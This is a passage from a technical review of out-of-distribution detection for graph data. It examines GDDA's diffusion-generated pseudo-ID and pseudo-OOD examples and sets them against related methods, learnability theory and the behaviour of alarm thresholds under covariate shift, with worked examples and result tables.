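The added factor comes from MOOD, a generator of new molecules for drug discovery. Lee, Jo and Hwang (2023), in *Exploring Chemical Space with Score-based Out-of-distribution Generation*, designed it because molecule generators tend to produce close copies of their training molecules. They treat OOD molecules as those with low likelihood, and model the probability that a noisy graph is OOD as proportional to p_t(G)^(−√λ). Adding the gradient of the logarithm of this expression to the score function gives

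∇ log p_t − √λ ∇ log p_t = (1 − √λ) ∇ log p_t.

GDDA uses λ where MOOD uses √λ, so a setting of 0.25 in GDDA corresponds to 0.0625 in MOOD.

According to Lee and colleagues, the weakened equation generates samples from a density proportional to p_t^(1−√λ), which would be p_t^(1−λ) in GDDA's notation. This is not true in general, as a simple case shows. Suppose each input is a single number from a standard normal distribution, and the forward process is

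dx = −½βx dt + √β dw,

where β sets how fast noise replaces the data. This process is called variance-preserving because the values keep a variance of 1 throughout. Their score function is therefore always −x.

In the reverse direction, the drift pushes values outward with strength ½β, while the weakened score function pulls them inward with strength (1 − λ)β. The net inward pull is (½ − λ)β, and the variance V of the generated values changes at the rate

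β[1 − (1 − 2λ)V].

If λ is below ½, the variance approaches 1/(1 − 2λ), which is 2 at λ = 0.25. Raising a standard normal density to the power 0.75 would give a variance of 1/0.75, or about 1.33. The actual variance is larger because the factor weakens the inward pull but not the outward push.

The next table compares the two variances when β adds up to 10 over the whole process.

| λ | Variance of p^(1−λ) | Variance of the generated values |
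|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 1.99 |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 4.46 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 11 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 443 |

A larger λ produces more unusual values, as Lee et al. intended, but the effect is hard to control because a small change in λ near ½ can multiply the spread. He et al. do not report the λ_c and λ_s they used.

Lee and colleagues warn that unfamiliar molecules may be chemically implausible or difficult to synthesize, so MOOD adds a second gradient from a network that predicts desired properties. GDDA has no similar check on its perturbed parts, so some may decode to vectors that no real graph would have. A detector can easily learn to reject such vectors without getting better at rejecting a real new class.

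### Whether class and domain separate

GDDA works as intended only if the semantic part contains the class and not the domain. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved that unsupervised learning cannot separate the factors behind a data set without built-in assumptions about both the model and the data.

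For example, suppose shape and colour are two independent numbers, each with a standard normal distribution. Rotating the pair by 45° gives two new numbers that each mix shape with colour but are also independent and standard normal, so both pairs fit the data equally well.

GDDA is partly supervised, because its training graphs have class labels. The classification loss forces c to contain class information, since a random style cannot supply it. However, no loss removes domain information from c.

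In a simplified version of the digit task, h contains only a shape a, which is 1 for a 6 and −1 for a 2, and a colour b, which is 1 for red and −1 for yellow. Suppose the semantic encoder learns c = 2a + b, and the style encoder always outputs 0.

| Graph | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red 6 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Yellow 6 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Red 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Yellow 2 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

Each value of c identifies both the shape and the colour. The decoder can take a from the sign of c, compute b as c − 2a, and ignore the style. The reconstruction and similarity losses are then zero, and the classification loss can be as low as with a perfect split.

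Under this solution, perturbing the style changes nothing, so the pseudo-ID examples are ordinary red and yellow digits. Perturbing c might give the value 5, which decodes to a = 1 and b = 3, a 6 in a new colour. GDDA would label this graph pseudo-OOD and train the detector to reject the kind of graph it should accept.

Training may not reach this solution, but He and colleagues do not report a test that would rule it out. One possible test is to train a classifier to predict the domain from c. If the classifier did much better than chance on new graphs, the semantic part would still contain information about the domain.

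Domain labels could improve the split, for example through a loss that penalizes the semantic encoder whenever a second network recovers the domain from c. GDDA has these labels but does not use them for the split. Locatello and colleagues recommend that researchers state what supervision and built-in assumptions a method relies on.

Even domain labels cover only the differences among the training domains. In RGB, red is (1, 0, 0) and yellow is (1, 1, 0), so they differ only in the green value. An encoder trained on red and yellow digits can learn to ignore the green value, but its training data has no examples of changes in the red and blue values, both of which are different in cyan (0, 1, 1). More varied training domains would reduce this problem.

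### New classes and rare members of known ones

Even with a perfect split, an unusual semantic part may come from a rare member of a known class rather than a new class. Suppose two known classes have semantic values centred on −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Near the end of the reverse process, almost every generated value is close to one centre or the other, and the earlier calculation applies to each class separately. If λ_c is below ½, the perturbation multiplies each class's variance by about 1/(1 − 2λ_c).

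At λ_c = 0.25, the standard deviation rises from 0.1 to 0.14. GDDA labels all the generated values pseudo-OOD, although about 83% of them still lie in the range that contains 95% of their known class. Almost none fall near 0, where a new class could lie.

Real semantic parts contain many numbers, which makes the perturbed examples easier to distinguish from real members of the class. With 100 independent features of variance 1, doubling the variance increases the typical distance from the class's centre from 10 to 14, farther than almost any real member. But the perturbed examples are spread around the known class in all directions, while a real new class has its own pattern, so they resemble badly distorted 6s more than 8s. A detector trained on them could still reject 8s if 8s are also far from the known classes, but it might also reject unusual 6s.

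The same perturbation can also serve the opposite purpose. Wang, Chang and Lin (2024), in *Mitigating Graph Covariate Shift via Score-based Out-of-distribution Augmentation*, use it to generate graphs of known classes in new domains, then train a classifier on them. Their method, OODA, does not split graphs into two parts, because they consider such a split difficult and perhaps impossible. It adds a class guide, a network that estimates the class y of a noisy graph, and uses the gradient

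(1 − √λ)[∇ log p_t(G) + ∇ log p_t(y | G)].

The first term pulls the graph towards the training data as a whole, and the second towards the chosen class. The next table gives accuracy in new domains on two datasets. The task in GOOD-Motif is to identify a small pattern attached to a larger graph, and the task in GOOD-SST2 is to classify sentences as positive or negative.

| Generated training graphs | GOOD-Motif | GOOD-SST2 |
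|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | 81.3% |
| Neither perturbation nor class guide | 68.6% | 80.9% |
| Perturbation only | 66.3% | 78.9% |
| Class guide only | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Both | 75.3% | 82.7% |

Perturbation alone lowered accuracy, which Wang, Chang and Lin attribute to graphs moving into arbitrary unfamiliar regions. Perturbation with the class guide raised accuracy by about one point. The standard deviations on GOOD-Motif are 4 to 7 points, so only the overall pattern is informative there. The full method raised accuracy on digits in a new colour from 28.6% to 54.6%.

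These results suggest that the perturbation alone does not determine whether a graph changes class or domain. OODA depends on its class guide for that, and GDDA depends on its split. Wang, Chang and Lin checked that the guide worked by measuring the average probability of the intended class, which stayed above 95% on GOOD-Motif. However, they measured it with the same network that had guided the generation, so the check was not independent.

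### Other ways to choose artificial outliers

PGOS looks for outliers between known groups, where GDDA's perturbation seldom goes if the groups are well separated. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Explore*, first train an autoencoder that arranges unlabelled ID graphs in clusters. A reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns from rewards, then moves through the space of graph vectors. If it is at distance d from the centre of a cluster with radius r, and d is less than r + δ, its reward is

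−(1 − (d − r)/δ)².

Beyond that distance, the cluster gives no penalty. With r = 1 and δ = 0.5, the reward is −9 at the centre, −0.25 at a distance of 1.25, and 0 from 1.5 onwards. The agent starts halfway between two cluster centres and cannot leave a sphere that encloses the training data. The autoencoder's decoder turns the points the agent visits into graphs, which PGOS uses as pseudo-OOD examples to train the contrastive detector GOOD-D.

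Over ten pairs of data sets, GOOD-D's average AUROC was 72.2% on its own and 83.4% with these examples. On the coloured version of the task, the agent could cause a new problem, because a known class in a new domain may also lie between clusters. The tests do not measure this, since each takes its OOD graphs from a different data set and does not require the detector to accept new domains. PGOS has no diffusion model, so its results also show that artificial outliers can help without one.

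According to Cai and colleagues, SA-Diff, a 2026 method, also uses a diffusion model that takes a class as input, but perturbs that input to generate valid graphs with altered semantics. The detector trains on these graphs and, after deployment, compares each test graph's distance to its nearest ID examples with its distance to the nearest generated ones. Perturbing the class input is a more direct way to seek a new class than looking for low density, but an input halfway between "2" and "6" might still produce an unusual 2 rather than a new class.

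### GDDA's results

He and colleagues tested GDDA on three data sets. GOOD-CMNIST contains 70,000 coloured digits in ten classes and seven domains. GOOD-SST2 contains 70,042 sentences in two classes and 55 domains. ogbg-molbbbp contains 1,777 molecules in three domains and two classes: those that cross the blood-brain barrier and those that do not.

The table gives mean AUROC with its standard deviation. "Energy" is the plain energy detector. IRM and DIR are methods for keeping a classifier accurate in new domains.

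| Method | GOOD-CMNIST | GOOD-SST2 | ogbg-molbbbp |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDDA | 77.96 ± 2.51% | 54.70 ± 1.16% | 56.01 ± 5.96% |
| Energy | 75.52 ± 2.52% | 52.80 ± 1.94% | 49.32 ± 8.52% |
| IRM | 67.95 ± 1.03% | 45.43 ± 1.71% | 29.50 ± 6.07% |
| DIR | 45.64 ± 1.23% | 49.31 ± 1.27% | 41.54 ± 7.87% |
| SCONE | 39.96 ± 0.34% | 47.99 ± 3.12% | 50.01 ± 7.13% |
| GOOD-D | 50.45 ± 0.03% | 49.53 ± 0.02% | 28.07 ± 0.03% |

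GDDA has the highest mean on all three, but its advantage over plain energy is small compared with the variation between runs. The paper does not state the number of runs. If there were five per method, none of the three gains in AUROC would be significant at the 5% level in a standard t-test. All three gains are positive, which gives the method some support.

FPR95 fell as well, though it remained high:

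| Method | GOOD-CMNIST | GOOD-SST2 | ogbg-molbbbp |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDDA | 78.89 ± 6.94% | 91.78 ± 1.31% | 88.01 ± 11.85% |
| Energy | 83.49 ± 6.11% | 94.85 ± 1.26% | 94.79 ± 3.89% |

The improvement is clearest on GOOD-SST2, where it would be statistically significant with five runs per method. GDDA still missed about nine in ten OOD graphs there, if FPR95 is the share of OOD graphs missed, as the paper's citation suggests.

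SCONE, a method for rejecting new classes while handling new domains, trains on extra unlabelled data that can include OOD examples. The paper does not specify what extra data SCONE received here. On ogbg-molbbbp, SCONE's AUPR was 52.93% and GDDA's was 51.72%, although the paper's table marks GDDA's figure as the best. The difference is much smaller than either method's standard deviation. On GOOD-CMNIST, SCONE did far worse than chance, with an FPR95 of 99.82%.

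Several other methods did far worse than chance on the molecules. GOOD-D's AUROC was 28.07%, which means it tended to score the molecules it should have flagged as more in-distribution than the ones it should have accepted. Reversing its ranking would have given an AUROC of 71.93%, compared with GDDA's 56.01%. A team could not have known to reverse the ranking without labelled examples, but the result shows that the graphs contained a stronger signal than GDDA detected.

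Classification accuracy was also low in some of the new domains. GDDA's classifier correctly labelled 51.31% of known-class graphs on GOOD-CMNIST and 54.16% on ogbg-molbbbp, compared with 55.07% and 56.12% for the plain energy method. Many of the graphs that GDDA was designed to accept in these two datasets would therefore still get wrong predictions. On GOOD-SST2, GDDA had the highest accuracy, 89.59%.

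### Unknown classes in two-class data

Two of the data sets have only two classes, and He and colleagues do not explain where the unknown classes came from. If they had held out one class as unknown, only one known class would have remained. A classifier trained on a single class would label every graph of that class correctly, but the reported accuracies are 89.59% and 54.16%. If they kept both classes as known, the OOD graphs must have come from another source.

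If the new-class examples came from another data set, a detector could succeed by recognizing the data set instead of the new class. The results on GOOD-SST2 and ogbg-molbbbp are therefore hard to interpret as tests of new-class detection.

GOOD-CMNIST is a better test because it has ten classes, but the paper does not list the digits held out in the experiment. The choice of digits could affect the result, since an 8 resembles a 6 more than a 1 does.

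### The contribution of the diffusion model

He and colleagues removed each kind of artificial example in turn. AUROC fell in both cases, and it fell further without the pseudo-OOD examples. The paper shows these results only in a chart. The larger drop makes sense, because without pseudo-OOD examples the energy loss lowers the energy of ID graphs but doesn't raise the energy of any others.

This test supports using artificial examples, but it does not show that a diffusion model is needed to make them. GDDA has a simpler source of new styles, the random numbers s′ from its first phase. Joining them to real semantic parts would produce pseudo-ID examples without diffusion. Adding noise to the semantic parts would produce simple pseudo-OOD examples in the same way. The paper does not compare GDDA with a version built like this.

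He et al. also plotted the artificial examples with t-SNE, a method for drawing many-dimensional data in two dimensions. The pseudo-ID examples spread mostly vertically and the pseudo-OOD examples mostly horizontally. The plot suggests that the two perturbations have different effects, but it cannot show that one changes the domain and the other the class, because the directions in a t-SNE plot have no fixed meaning.

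### GOLD and the value of an updated generator

*GOLD* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) detects out-of-distribution nodes and compares a latent diffusion model with a simpler generator, a variational autoencoder. The diffusion model is the default and generates embeddings instead of complete nodes. The autoencoder generates an embedding in a single step. Like GDDA, GOLD runs its generator only during training.

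Unlike GDDA, it does not perturb the generator. Training alternates between two steps:

1. The GNN stays fixed while the generator learns to imitate its embeddings of ID nodes.
2. The generator stays fixed while the GNN and a small detector network learn to classify the ID nodes and to separate their energies from those of the generated embeddings.

The generated embeddings start out similar to the real ID embeddings. They become pseudo-OOD examples because the second step moves the real embeddings away from them. The generator then learns to match the real embeddings in their new positions, which keeps its examples close to the boundary that the detector has to learn.

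This table gives AUROC on three of the paper's five data sets. GOLD builds on GNNSafe, which spreads energies along the edges.

| Detector | Twitch | Cora | Arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNSafe | 66.8% | 91.3% | 71.1% |
| GOLD, diffusion model | 99.5% | 95.8% | 73.9% |
| GOLD, variational autoencoder | 99.3% | 90.0% | 71.5% |
| GOLD, diffusion model trained once and then fixed | 84.6% | 89.6% | 69.8% |

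The diffusion model did better than the autoencoder by 5.8 points on Cora and 2.4 on Arxiv, but by less than 0.3 on Twitch and the two remaining data sets. It took 245 seconds to train on Arxiv, compared with 81 for the autoencoder. Updating the generator made a larger difference, as AUROC fell by 4 to 15 points when the researchers trained the diffusion model only once.

GDDA also trains its generator once, so it may be worth testing a version that updates its artificial examples as the detector learns. The comparison with GOLD is imperfect, because a fixed copy of GOLD's generator keeps producing imitations of ID nodes, while GDDA deliberately perturbs its examples to make them unusual.

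GOLD's best result, on Twitch, also comes from a different task. The OOD nodes there come from other regions, and GDDA's detector should accept that change of domain. In Cai and colleagues' controlled test, GOLD accepted about as many new-class nodes as a random detector would.

### Work since GDDA

Cai and colleagues' survey lists no other method designed for GDDA's exact task, for whole graphs or for nodes. The closest later work on diffusion-made examples addresses supervised outlier detection, in which a team has some labelled outliers but too few to train on. *Data Augmentation for Supervised Graph Outlier Detection via Latent Diffusion Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a latent diffusion model to generate more. *GOCM* replaces the many denoising steps with a single step to reduce computation. Both methods start from known kinds of outlier, whereas GDDA has no examples of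 the classes it must reject.

Extending GDDA to nodes would require deciding how to connect an artificial node to the graph, since message passing needs neighbours as well as features. GOLD avoids most of this problem by generating embeddings that already include information from a node's neighbours. According to Cai and colleagues, another method, LLMGuard, has a language model write the text of an artificial node and then predicts which edges it should have.

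A node-level version would also have to separate class from domain when neighbours contribute to both. In a payment network, a new region could change an account's trading partners without changing its class, and a new kind of fraud could change the same links. Cai and colleagues recommend connecting artificial embeddings to observable changes in the graph. This would let investigators check whether a pseudo-OOD account represents a new kind of fraud or an ordinary account in a new region.

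## Whether one detector can reject new classes and accept covariate shift

GDDA's detector should accept a cyan 6 and reject a cyan 8, but these two aims may conflict. Many detectors reject new classes by training the classifier to be uncertain about them. If the network represents cyan 8s and cyan 6s similarly, it becomes uncertain about both. It then classifies the 6s less accurately, and the detector rejects more of them. This conflict affects teams that want to accept known classes from new domains, but not teams that want to flag every change of source.

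### The sensitive-robust dilemma

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, prove a version of this argument, which they call the sensitive-robust dilemma. Their theorem sets a lower limit on a classifier's loss on known classes after covariate shift:

loss ≥ C − √2 × average of √(L − log K) − 2d.

- The **loss** is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class.
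- **L** measures how far the model is from complete uncertainty about a new-class input. It equals −(1/K) Σ log pₖ, where K is the number of known classes, and its lowest value is log K, when all classes have the same probability. The average runs over new-class inputs.
- **d** measures how differently models of the same family can treat the two groups. Two models disagree on an input by half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities. Over all pairs of models, d is the largest amount by which average disagreement on shifted known classes exceeds average disagreement on new classes.
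- **C** is a constant that does not depend on the trained model.

Making the model more uncertain about new classes lowers L, which raises the limit on the loss. The limit is highest when d is small, because the model then has to treat the two groups alike.

If every input has one certain label and the family includes a model that always gives all K known classes equal probability, the constant in the proof is C = 1 − 2/K, which is 0.8 for ten classes. With complete uncertainty about new classes and d = 0.1, the loss on shifted known classes is then at least 0.6. A model that gives every correct class a probability of 55% has a loss of about 0.6 and still makes only correct predictions, so the theorem limits confidence but not accuracy. With two classes, as in predicting whether a molecule crosses the blood-brain barrier, C is 0 and the theorem sets no limit.

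The assumption that d is small is also strong. Suppose some network in the family could accept 95% of cyan 6s and only 55% of cyan 8s. Turning those decisions into class predictions gives a pair of models with d of at least 0.4, which reduces the limit for ten classes to zero. The theorem thus applies only when the networks can barely distinguish the two groups. Zhang and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that new classes can be anything, so some will closely resemble known ones. This is reasonable for one class, such as an 8 that looks like a 6, but d compares whole distributions, and a few similar inputs hardly change it.

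The theorem directly covers detectors based on MSP, whether or not they train on OOD examples. For energy detectors, Zhang and colleagues give a less formal argument. Training raises the energy of an OOD example by lowering each class output in proportion to that class's probability. If the outputs are (4, 1, 0), training lowers the first about 20 times as much as the second, so the outputs tend to even out and the prediction becomes uncertain. GDDA uses an energy loss of this kind and is less accurate than plain energy on two of three data sets, as this argument would lead us to expect. But high energy does not require an uncertain prediction, since lowering all outputs equally also raises the energy.

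Zhang and colleagues say their analysis does not directly apply to detectors with a separate output for OOD detection. A detector with its own network, such as one based on diffusion likelihood, cannot affect the classifier's accuracy, but it may still raise false alarms on new domains.

### Accuracy lost in tests on photographs

The clearest measurements of the conflict come from images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports a test of outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to give all known classes equal probability on pictures of other things. The researchers trained one network normally on CIFAR-10 and another with added outlier photographs, and averaged three runs of each. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of six OOD sets, but not on handwritten digits, which look little like the outliers. It also reduced accuracy on known classes by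 more than 10% on photographs from other collections and on corrupted ones. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell too, so covariate shift does not explain the whole loss.

Zhang and colleagues used the same outlier photographs and found a smaller drop in accuracy on noisy pictures, from 87.4% to 80.5%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures barely changed. They added the outliers during a short final stage of training, whereas the other experiment used them from the start.

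The downside also depends on how much weight training gives to the outliers. This table shows their results for an energy detector on CIFAR-10. FPR95 is the share of new-class pictures that the detector misses.

| Weight of the outlier loss | Errors on noisy photographs | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6% | 20.6% |
| 0.0001 | 9.5% | 14.7% |
| 0.001 | 10.3% | 13.5% |
| 0.01 | 16.4% | 8.2% |
| 0.1 | 24.4% | 6.1% |

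The smallest weight improved detection without reducing accuracy, and the conflict between the two became serious only at higher weights. On a larger set of photographs with 200 classes, training with outliers never lowered accuracy by more than about 1.5 points, but it also did little to improve detection.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Zhang and colleagues' method, decoupled uncertainty learning, does not treat uncertainty about the class as the sign of a new class. It treats the classifier's outputs as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. Dividing each parameter by the sum of all the parameters gives the prediction. Parameters of (180, 10, 10) and (18, 1, 1) both predict 90%, 5% and 5%, but the second distribution is more spread out. This spread is the distributional uncertainty, and it can be high even when the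 prediction strongly favours one class.

The method starts from a trained classifier and, on outlier examples, raises the distributional uncertainty while penalizing any change in the predicted class probabilities. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy on noisy photographs was 88.0%, compared with 87.4% for the original classifier, and its FPR95 was 5.9%, compared with 42.0% for MSP. Ordinary training with an energy loss had a lower FPR95, 3.6%, but its accuracy on noisy photographs was 79.0%.

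These results show that a classifier can stay accurate on noisy photographs while a detector built on it rejects new classes. They do not show that the detector accepts the noisy photographs, because FPR95 compares new classes only with ordinary photographs. Distributional uncertainty is supposed to rise when test data differ from training data, so a new domain could raise it too. The method also needs suitable outliers, and GDDA's artificial ones may be less informative than the real photographs used here.

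### Unlabelled data from deployment

A team can use the unlabelled inputs its model receives after deployment to learn which changes to accept. Wang and Li (2024), in *Bridging OOD Detection and Generalization*, analyse training on labelled ID photographs together with an unlabelled mixture. In their experiments, the mixture is 40% ordinary photographs, 50% noisy photographs of known classes and 10% pictures of new classes.

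Their data are photographs rather than graphs, but their analysis represents them as a graph. Each node is an altered copy of a photograph, such as a blurred or cropped one, and the edge between two copies is stronger when they are more likely to come from the same photograph or from labelled photographs of the same class. The top eigenvectors of the adjacency matrix, which are its main directions of variation, give each copy an embedding. In practice, a network learns these embeddings by pulling those of linked copies together and pushing others apart.

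In their main example, the known classes are angels and tigers. The labelled pictures are sketches, and the unlabelled ones include paintings of both classes and pictures of pandas. Let α be the strength of the link between pictures of the same class in different styles, and β the strength of the link between different classes in the same style. For one choice of weights, Wang and Li prove that if

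(9/8)α > β,

a simple classifier trained on the sketches makes no errors on the paintings. If the inequality is reversed, painted angels and painted tigers get the same embedding, and no classifier can separate them. Pandas get a direction of their own in both cases.

The pandas are easy to detect as a new class because they have only weak links to both styles. A cyan 8 is harder because, like a painted panda, it shares its style with the known classes that the detector must separate it from.

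The next table gives results with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and two kinds of OOD images. Every method except MSP used the unlabelled mixture.

| Method | Accuracy on noisy photographs (house-number test) | House numbers missed | Accuracy on noisy photographs (texture test) | Textures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 75.1% | 48.5% | 75.1% | 59.3% |
| Outlier exposure | 37.6% | 0.8% | 44.7% | 29.4% |
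| Energy with outliers | 20.7% | 0.9% | 49.3% | 16.4% |
| SCONE | 84.7% | 10.9% | 85.6% | 37.2% |
| Wang and Li | 86.6% | 0.1% | 81.4% | 12.1% |

Outlier exposure did badly on noisy photographs because it treats the whole mixture as outliers, although nine in ten pictures in it belong to known classes. SCONE did well here with the kind of data it was designed for, but it did worse than chance on GDDA's coloured digits. Wang and Li's detector flags pictures whose embeddings are far from those of ID examples. In their plots, noisy photographs lie close to ordinary ones, which suggests that the detector would accept many of them. However, the mixture contained the same kinds of noise and OOD picture as the test, so the results do not cover classes that first appear after training.

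### Open-set adaptation between graphs

Two 2025 methods apply the same idea to real graph data. In open-set graph domain adaptation, a model trains on a labelled source graph and an unlabelled target graph that also contains new classes. It must assign each target node to a known class or mark it "unknown".

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Set Cross-Network Node Classification via Unknown-Excluded Adversarial Graph Domain Alignment*, propose UAGA, which works in two stages:

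1. **Separation.** A classifier with one extra output for "unknown" learns to give each target node a 50% probability of being unknown. The GNN that computes the node vectors learns to push this probability away from 50%, which divides the target nodes roughly into known and unknown.
2. **Adaptation.** UAGA groups the target nodes into clusters and gives a node a provisional label mainly when its cluster and the classifier agree. A second network then tries to tell which graph each node came from. The GNN learns to make this hard for nodes of known classes and easy for nodes that seem unknown.

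Shen and colleagues tested UAGA on three networks of computer science papers from different sources and periods, with five topics as known classes and four as unknown. They report the H-score, which combines accuracy on known and unknown target nodes:

H = 2 × known accuracy × unknown accuracy / (known accuracy + unknown accuracy).

A method that is right on 90% of known nodes and 45% of unknown ones has an H-score of 60%. Unlike the measure used for the image results, the H-score counts a rejected node of a known class as an error, so it covers both aims. The table gives results for models trained on papers published in 2012–2015 and tested on papers from 2004–2011. Accuracy on known classes is averaged over the classes.

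| Method | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC for unknown classes | H-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OODGAT, for new classes within one graph | 18.6% | 71.7% | 35.9% |
| AdaGCN, for new domains without new classes | 62.5% | 56.6% | 31.7% |
| UAGA | 71.0% | 71.9% | 53.9% |

The first two methods each meet one aim and fail at the other, while UAGA does reasonably well at both. Its H-score ranged from 52% to 61% across the six pairs of networks. UAGA treats unknown nodes differently from known ones by pushing them away from the source graph. When Shen and colleagues removed this step, the H-score fell from 56% to 43% on one pair and from 61% to 35% on another, while accuracy on known classes did not change.

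*Towards Unsupervised Open-Set Graph Domain Adaptation via Dual Reprogramming* (Zhang and He, 2025) also changes the target graph. Its method, GraphRTA, adjusts node features, adds or removes a limited number of edges, and switches off network weights that contribute little to reducing the loss. It uses the spread of each target node's class probabilities to estimate how likely the node is to belong to an unknown class, then trains the GNN to bring known target nodes closer to the source graph and keep unknown ones apart.

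GraphRTA had the best H-score in most tests, but even an H-score of 60% leaves many errors. It scored 59% to 66% between citation networks with three of five topics known, 46% to 51% between periods of the Arxiv network with 30 of 40 subjects known, and 30% to 36% between the websites of different universities. When only two topics were known in the citation networks, its scores fell to between 41% and 54%. This drop matters for tasks such as fraud detection, which often have two classes.

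All these methods need unlabelled data from the deployment setting that already includes both shifted known classes and new classes. They also need retraining for each new setting. GDDA needs only labelled graphs from several training domains, and generates its own examples of data it might encounter after deployment.

The difference matters more for payment monitoring than for compound screening. A laboratory usually has its whole collection of compounds before screening begins, so it could train on them without labels, but a payment monitor has to judge the first transactions of a new scam before any of them can be in its training data. UAGA also picks 2,000 to 4,000 target nodes as likely unknowns in networks of fewer than 10,000 nodes, which would suit a new research topic better than a rare kind of fraud.

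### The limits set by learnability theory

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) call OOD detection learnable if, as the training set grows, the expected error of some algorithm trained only on ID data approaches the lowest its family of classifiers allows, for every pair of ID and OOD distributions it might face. They prove that OOD detection is not learnable in this sense when the OOD distribution can be anything, for any family of classifiers that can both accept and reject inputs. They conclude that "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection algorithm".

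For example, suppose that money in a payment network starts to circulate in a ring of accounts in a new region, and no training graph contains such a ring. The ring might be how honest traders there settle their debts, in which case it belongs to a known class and the detector should accept it. Or it might be a new laundering scheme, which the detector should reject. The training data are the same in both cases, so the detector flags such rings with the same probability q. Its error rate on them is q in the first case and 1 − q in the second, which averages to one half whatever the algorithm.

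Fang and colleagues give a necessary and sufficient condition for OOD detection to be learnable when there are finitely many possible ID distributions and the inputs lie in a bounded region. For each ID distribution, one decision rule must come close to the lowest possible error on the ID data and on every OOD distribution that could accompany it. A scam that pays fifty accounts in the same pattern as an ordinary payroll breaks this condition, because any rule that accepts the payroll also accepts the scam. The detector would need another feature, such as the age of the receiving accounts, to separate the two.

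Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that detection can fail even when ID and OOD inputs do not coincide, because OOD inputs may lie in the gaps between training examples, however small those gaps become. If a fraction *a* of all inputs is OOD, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below *a*(1 − *a*) in every such case. For *a* = 10%, this bound is 9%, hardly better than the 10% error of a detector that accepts everything.

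Garov and Chaudhuri also give two conditions under which detection is learnable. The first is that every OOD input is more than a known distance τ from every ID input. A detector can then accept anything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training set grows. The second is that ID and OOD inputs do not overlap and either distribution has a smooth density with a known limit on how fast it changes.

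This guarantee assumes that the training data come from the whole ID population. Under covariate shift they do not, so an example of a known class from a new domain must also be within τ of a training example to be accepted. Suppose a detector should accept propane and reject dimethyl ether, and its only training molecule is ethanol. If the FGW distance weights bonds and elements equally, the ether is closer to ethanol than propane is, so no value of τ works. With 90% of the weight on bonds, the distances are 0.07 for propane and 0.13 for the ether, so τ = 0.1 accepts propane and rejects the ether.

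### When one detector can do both

A detector can reject new classes and accept covariate shift if it measures difference so that shifted known classes are close to the training data and new classes are far away. The graphs must contain features that distinguish the two groups, and the detector's representation must keep those features. There must also be a basis for ignoring some changes and reacting to others. This can come from prior knowledge, such as the fact that a digit's colour doesn't determine which digit it is, from several training domains that vary in the same ways as the new ones, or from unlabelled deployment data that already contain both kinds of change.

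GDDA's artificial examples serve the same purpose, but only if real domains and classes follow its division between style and semantic parts. The detector can then work without any deployment data. Where that division does not hold, more artificial examples of the same kind will not correct the detector.

No detector can reject a new class and accept a shifted known class when the two look the same in the data it receives, as with the payroll and the scam. A detector also isn't guaranteed to do both when the training data fit two possible situations that call for opposite decisions, as with the ring of accounts. In those cases, a team needs labels from the new domain, a more informative feature, or a person to check the flagged inputs.

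Before deployment, a team can test a detector by leaving both a known domain and a known class out of training. If the data contain digits in several colours, for example, the team could leave out everything yellow and every 6. The detector should then accept yellow 2s and reject yellow 6s, and the classifier should label the yellow 2s correctly. Repeating the test with different pairs of domain and class would show whether success depends on the pair chosen.

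## Alarm thresholds after the data have shifted

A detector that ranks new classes above known ones still needs a threshold to raise an alarm. Teams usually choose this threshold using pre-deployment data. If covariate shift then moves the detection scores, the number of alarms can change greatly even if the ranking stays just as good.

### Good ranking with too many alarms

Suppose detection scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 0 for ID inputs and 2 for OOD inputs. A threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of ID inputs. The table shows what happens at that threshold when a new domain shifts both groups' scores by the same amount.

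| Change in all detection scores | AUROC | ID inputs flagged | OOD inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 5% | 64% |
| Up by 1 | 92% | 26% | 91% |
| Down by 1 | 92% | 0.4% | 26% |

AUROC compares the scores of ID and OOD inputs, so it doesn't change when all scores move by the same amount. After the upward move, reviewers receive five times as many false alarms. After the downward move, the monitor misses three-quarters of OOD inputs, which is harder to notice because it raises hardly any alarms. Real shifts can move scores downward. In tests by Viviers and colleagues, for example, blurring photographs raised their likelihood, which would lower their detection scores.

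FPR95 does not reveal the problem either, because researchers set its threshold after the shift. Cai and colleagues, for instance, choose it from the detection scores of the ID nodes in the test graph. In the example, this gives an FPR95 (the share of OOD inputs missed) of 36% in every row. A team running a deployed detector cannot set its threshold this way, because it does not know which incoming inputs are ID.

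A team cannot tell from the alarm rate alone whether to change the threshold. If 1% of inputs are OOD, the upward move raises the share of flagged inputs from 5.6% to 26.6%. The same increase would occur without covariate shift if the share of OOD inputs rose from 1% to 37%. The team should raise the threshold in the first case, but leave it alone and investigate in the second. Checking 100 randomly chosen inputs would distinguish the two cases, since about one would be OOD in the first and about 37 in the second.

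### Rare unknown classes

Even when the scores have not shifted, most alarms are false if unknown classes are rare. GDDA's FPR95 on the coloured digits was 78.89%. Suppose a monitor with the same FPR95 receives 10,000 graphs, of which 100 belong to unknown classes. The numbers of true and false alarms depend on whether the FPR95 treats the known or the unknown classes as positive.

| | OOD as positive | ID as positive |
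|---|---|---|
| Unknown-class graphs flagged | 95 | 21 |
| False alarms | 7,810 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 1.2% | 4.1% |

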